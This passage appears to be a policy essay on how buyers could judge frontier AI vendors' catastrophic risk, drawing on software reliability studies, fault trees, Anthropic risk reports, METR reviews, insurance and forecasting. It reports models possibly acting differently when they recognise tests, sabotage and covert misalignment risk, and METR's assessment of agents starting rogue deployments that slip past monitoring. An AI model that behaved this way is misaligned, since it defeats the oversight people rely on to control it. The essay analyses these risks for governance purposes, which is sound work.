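Ten vendors with five clean years each could pool them into 50, which gives a bound of about 6%. But pooling assumes that all ten are equally risky, and buyers want to know which are safer. Five clean years are weak evidence of that. A vendor with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe gets through five years without one 99.5% of the time, and a vendor with a 1-in-10 chance does so 59% of the time. If half of vendors were of each kind, five clean years would raise a buyer's confidence that it had picked the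 safer kind from 50% to 63%.

The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes for 3,000 years. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A year without incident with one model is weak evidence about the safety of its successor.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), two NASA researchers considered a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, removing six bugs had cut the failure rate to about 1 in 1,300 inputs. If the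 trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 to meet the requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined other grounds for confidence, such as good engineering practice and back-up systems. Each supported only limited claims, and even combined they often fell short of the required dependability by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed limit for all software. Cheap computers had since made it feasible to simulate very long periods of operation. The main weakness is then possible errors in the simulation or in the program that checks the software's output.

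An AI vendor could likewise simulate 3,000 years of work in a few weeks by running many copies of its model. This would be worth doing, but it would show that the real chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 only if the simulation included the situations that lead to disasters and the model behaved as it would in real use. The model might behave differently because it may recognise that it is being tested.

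### How engineers argue for safe airliners and reactors

Airlines can't prove from their records that they meet their safety targets either. Regulators want some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to log the three billion failure-free hours needed to show that it meets this target.

Engineers instead build the argument from parts. They can run hundreds of identical pumps until some break to measure how often the pump fails. They also know from decades of accident investigations that such parts fail when metal cracks, seals leak or wires wear through. Then they draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a plane loses control only when three hydraulic systems fail on the same flight, and each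 fails once in 1,000 flights, the chance is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Engineers also use the analysis to set a limit on how often each part may fail, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design.

The multiplication works only if the three systems fail independently. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines jet broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. If something like that happened once in 100,000 flights, the risk would be about 10,000 times the figure from the fault tree.

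Software makes this worse, because a programming mistake is present in every copy from the start. Airlines could install programs written by separate teams, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can show by experiment that such programs fail independently at these low rates. Littlewood and Strigini criticized the aviation standard of the time for requiring a tiny failure probability but accepting weaker evidence because nobody could prove it. Nuclear regulators face the same problem. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, was supposed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. By 2011 the requirement for a newer British design was one in a billion, but methods for proving such rates had not improved comparably.

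So even these industries have gaps, but AI developers lack most of what they do have.

| Part of the argument | Airliners and reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of parts | Engineers test many identical pumps | A model has no separate parts with failure rates that anyone can measure |
| Known ways to fail | Decades of accident investigations | Developers were still being surprised in 2026 |
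| Fault tree | Many branches end in measured rates | Anyone can draw one, but the most important numbers are guesses |
| Independent back-ups | Separate systems that sometimes share a weakness | Several safeguards, but nobody knows how often they would fail together |

A vendor can measure some parts of this risk, such as how often a filter lets through a known type of dangerous request, but not how often a model would try to do serious harm when it had a real opportunity.

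### The risk report

Frontier developers have started to offer risk reports instead. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment contains eight numbered claims, each with its own evidence. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

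These words are hard to turn into the number that the clause requires. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is severely misaligned, has strong covert abilities and gets past the safeguards, and that these three things are independent. One reader might take the words to mean 1%, 10% and 30%, which multiply to 0.03%. Another might take them to mean 5%, 20% and 40%, which multiply to 0.4%. The vendor meets the 1-in-1,000 condition on the first reading, but on the second the risk is four times the limit.

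Anthropic also gives its overall ratings in words rather than numbers. In its 2025 pilot report, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Buyers and vendors could argue at length about what "significant" means.

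In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its classifiers, the automated filters that should block requests for help with such weapons, had a gap for eleven months. The earlier rating relied on a safeguard that was not working as Anthropic believed, and no outsider could have known this from reading the report.

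A contract that required a rating of "very low" would have punished Anthropic for admitting that a risk had grown, and a numerical limit would do the same.

The report is nonetheless useful. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, such as relevant abilities changing suddenly as models get larger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi started out sceptical of these reports but came round because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. The report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which a coalition shouldn't accept as an outside opinion.

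### What METR's reviewers saw and doubted

METR has reviewed several of these reports, with very different amounts of evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR staff read only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic gave METR much wider access that autumn. Under the older terms, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

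According to thezvi's summary of the review, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. These positions are compatible, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But METR's agreement gives buyers limited assurance. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's own account, so they could find a gap in the reasoning but not a false statement about, for example, how many of its models' actions the company monitors.

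METR's second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), covers risks from AI systems that speed up AI research. For this review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it doubted the claim that those models had not reached Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and thought they plausibly had.

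Observers also disagree about the models that came later. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic disagreed in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi calls Anthropic's judgements about its risk categories "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. An arbitrator would find it even harder to tell a 1-in-900 chance of catastrophe from a 1-in-1,100 chance.

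Some of these judgements again rely partly on a clean record. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was over how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. METR's confidence came partly from customers having used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is fair evidence that the model had no dramatic abilities that everyone had missed, because thousands of users would probably have found them. It is very weak evidence about rare disasters, because even eight weeks without one rule out only a weekly chance above 31%.

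The reviews also come late. By 5 November, when METR published its view of the July models, Anthropic had finished training two newer ones. A buyer who relied on "low" in November was relying on an opinion about models that Anthropic's own researchers had probably stopped using for their hardest work.

### One report on four developers

Earlier in the year METR had tried to assess several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

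Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's raw chain of thought, along with confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR ran its own tests and wrote each company a private report. The companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR organised the evidence by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

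METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It gave no probability, and "plausibly" covers a wide range of them. METR expected potential rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR acknowledged that this did little to hold companies to account. Any of them could have left before approving its disclosures, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out after seeing an unfavorable draft. METR also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between them. These compromises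 may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but they deny a purchasing coalition what it most needs, a way to tell the vendors apart.

### Insurers' prices and forecasters' estimates

An insurer's price partly reflects its estimate of the risk, and it loses money if that estimate is wrong, but a buyer can't work out the estimate from the price alone. Suppose a policy pays $500 million after a catastrophe. An insurer that puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 expects to pay out $500,000 a year, and might charge $1.5 million to cover its costs and the uncertainty. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 400 expects to pay out $1.25 million a year, and could charge the same $1.5 million by adding a smaller margin.

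The premium would also reflect only the losses the insurer might have to pay. Under a policy capped at $500 million, the insurer owes the same amount whether the damage is $500 million or $500 billion. With no past catastrophes to learn from, it would have to work from the same risk reports as everyone else. For similar reasons, the United States has never left nuclear accidents entirely to insurers. Each operator buys a fixed amount of private cover, the operators jointly pay for a further layer of losses, and federal law limits their liability beyond that. A coalition could still require its vendors to carry insurance and disclose the premium, since a sudden rise or a refusal to renew would be a good reason to ask questions.

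Forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. Most people in his field think such risks are more likely to be a few years away, and many outside it reject the premises. These estimates also cover the world or the industry as a whole, so a buyer couldn't use them to decide which vendor to avoid.

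Buyers also cannot find out quickly which forecasters are right. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%, the first gives a 99% chance of ten years without one and the second gives 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Forecasts of measurable things can be checked sooner, but the results are not always encouraging. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, is better informed than nearly anyone a coalition could hire. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was roughly 2.

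Forecasts would be more useful for smaller events, such as whether a vendor will report another agent break-in by June. The coalition could score these forecasts within months and listen to the forecasters who did best, although skill at predicting break-ins may not carry over to catastrophes.

### Asking for the argument

Some engineers would drop risk levels. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who think that putting a probability on design faults is infeasible, and that demanding one wastes resources and tempts people to fool themselves. On this view, a buyer should ask the vendor to explain why it believes its models are safe enough, and have a competent outsider look for flaws in the reasoning. Britain's Ministry of Defence has bought software in a similar way, by asking contractors to justify the reliability of the system they deliver.

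Reviewers can often find a bad step in an argument without knowing the true risk. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered automated research, then published a second version of its review because Anthropic was going to change the report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence beyond the public text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

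Littlewood and Strigini themselves want to keep probabilities. They argue that doubt is naturally a matter of probability, and that people who disagree about which practices make a system safer have to compare how often the resulting systems would fail. They want engineers to state each claim along with their confidence in it. They also warn that schemes that reward only compliance give people little incentive to learn whether the practices work. A vendor that owed its customers only "a reasoned argument" could write a 186-page one without learning whether its own practices work.

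The best arrangement is probably to require the argument and the review, and to ask for a number without attaching a penalty to it. A vendor that has to write "1 in 500, and we are not at all sure" gives buyers something to question next time, and it has little reason to shade the figure if nobody can leave because of it. The enforceable part could read:

> Every six months the vendor shall publish a report on its catastrophic risks that covers every model it uses, including those it uses only internally. The report shall list the assumptions on which each conclusion depends. If the vendor learns that an assumption was false, it shall tell the coalition within 14 days. A reviewer from the attached list, with access to the evidence behind the report, shall publish a review within 60 days. If the reviewer states that the evidence does not support a conclusion, and the vendor does not correct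 the report within 30 days, any member may end its contract.

Under this clause, Anthropic would have had to notify its customers within two weeks of finding the gap in its filters. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold would have started the 30 days, and an arbitrator could have settled any dispute by reading the review and the corrected report. Even with the clause, nobody would know how likely a catastrophe is. Littlewood and Strigini thought that when nobody can prove a system meets a strict safety requirement, the honest course is to treat accepting the remaining risk as a social and political decision. Members of a coalition would likewise have to decide for themselves whether to buy from a vendor whose level of risk is unknown.
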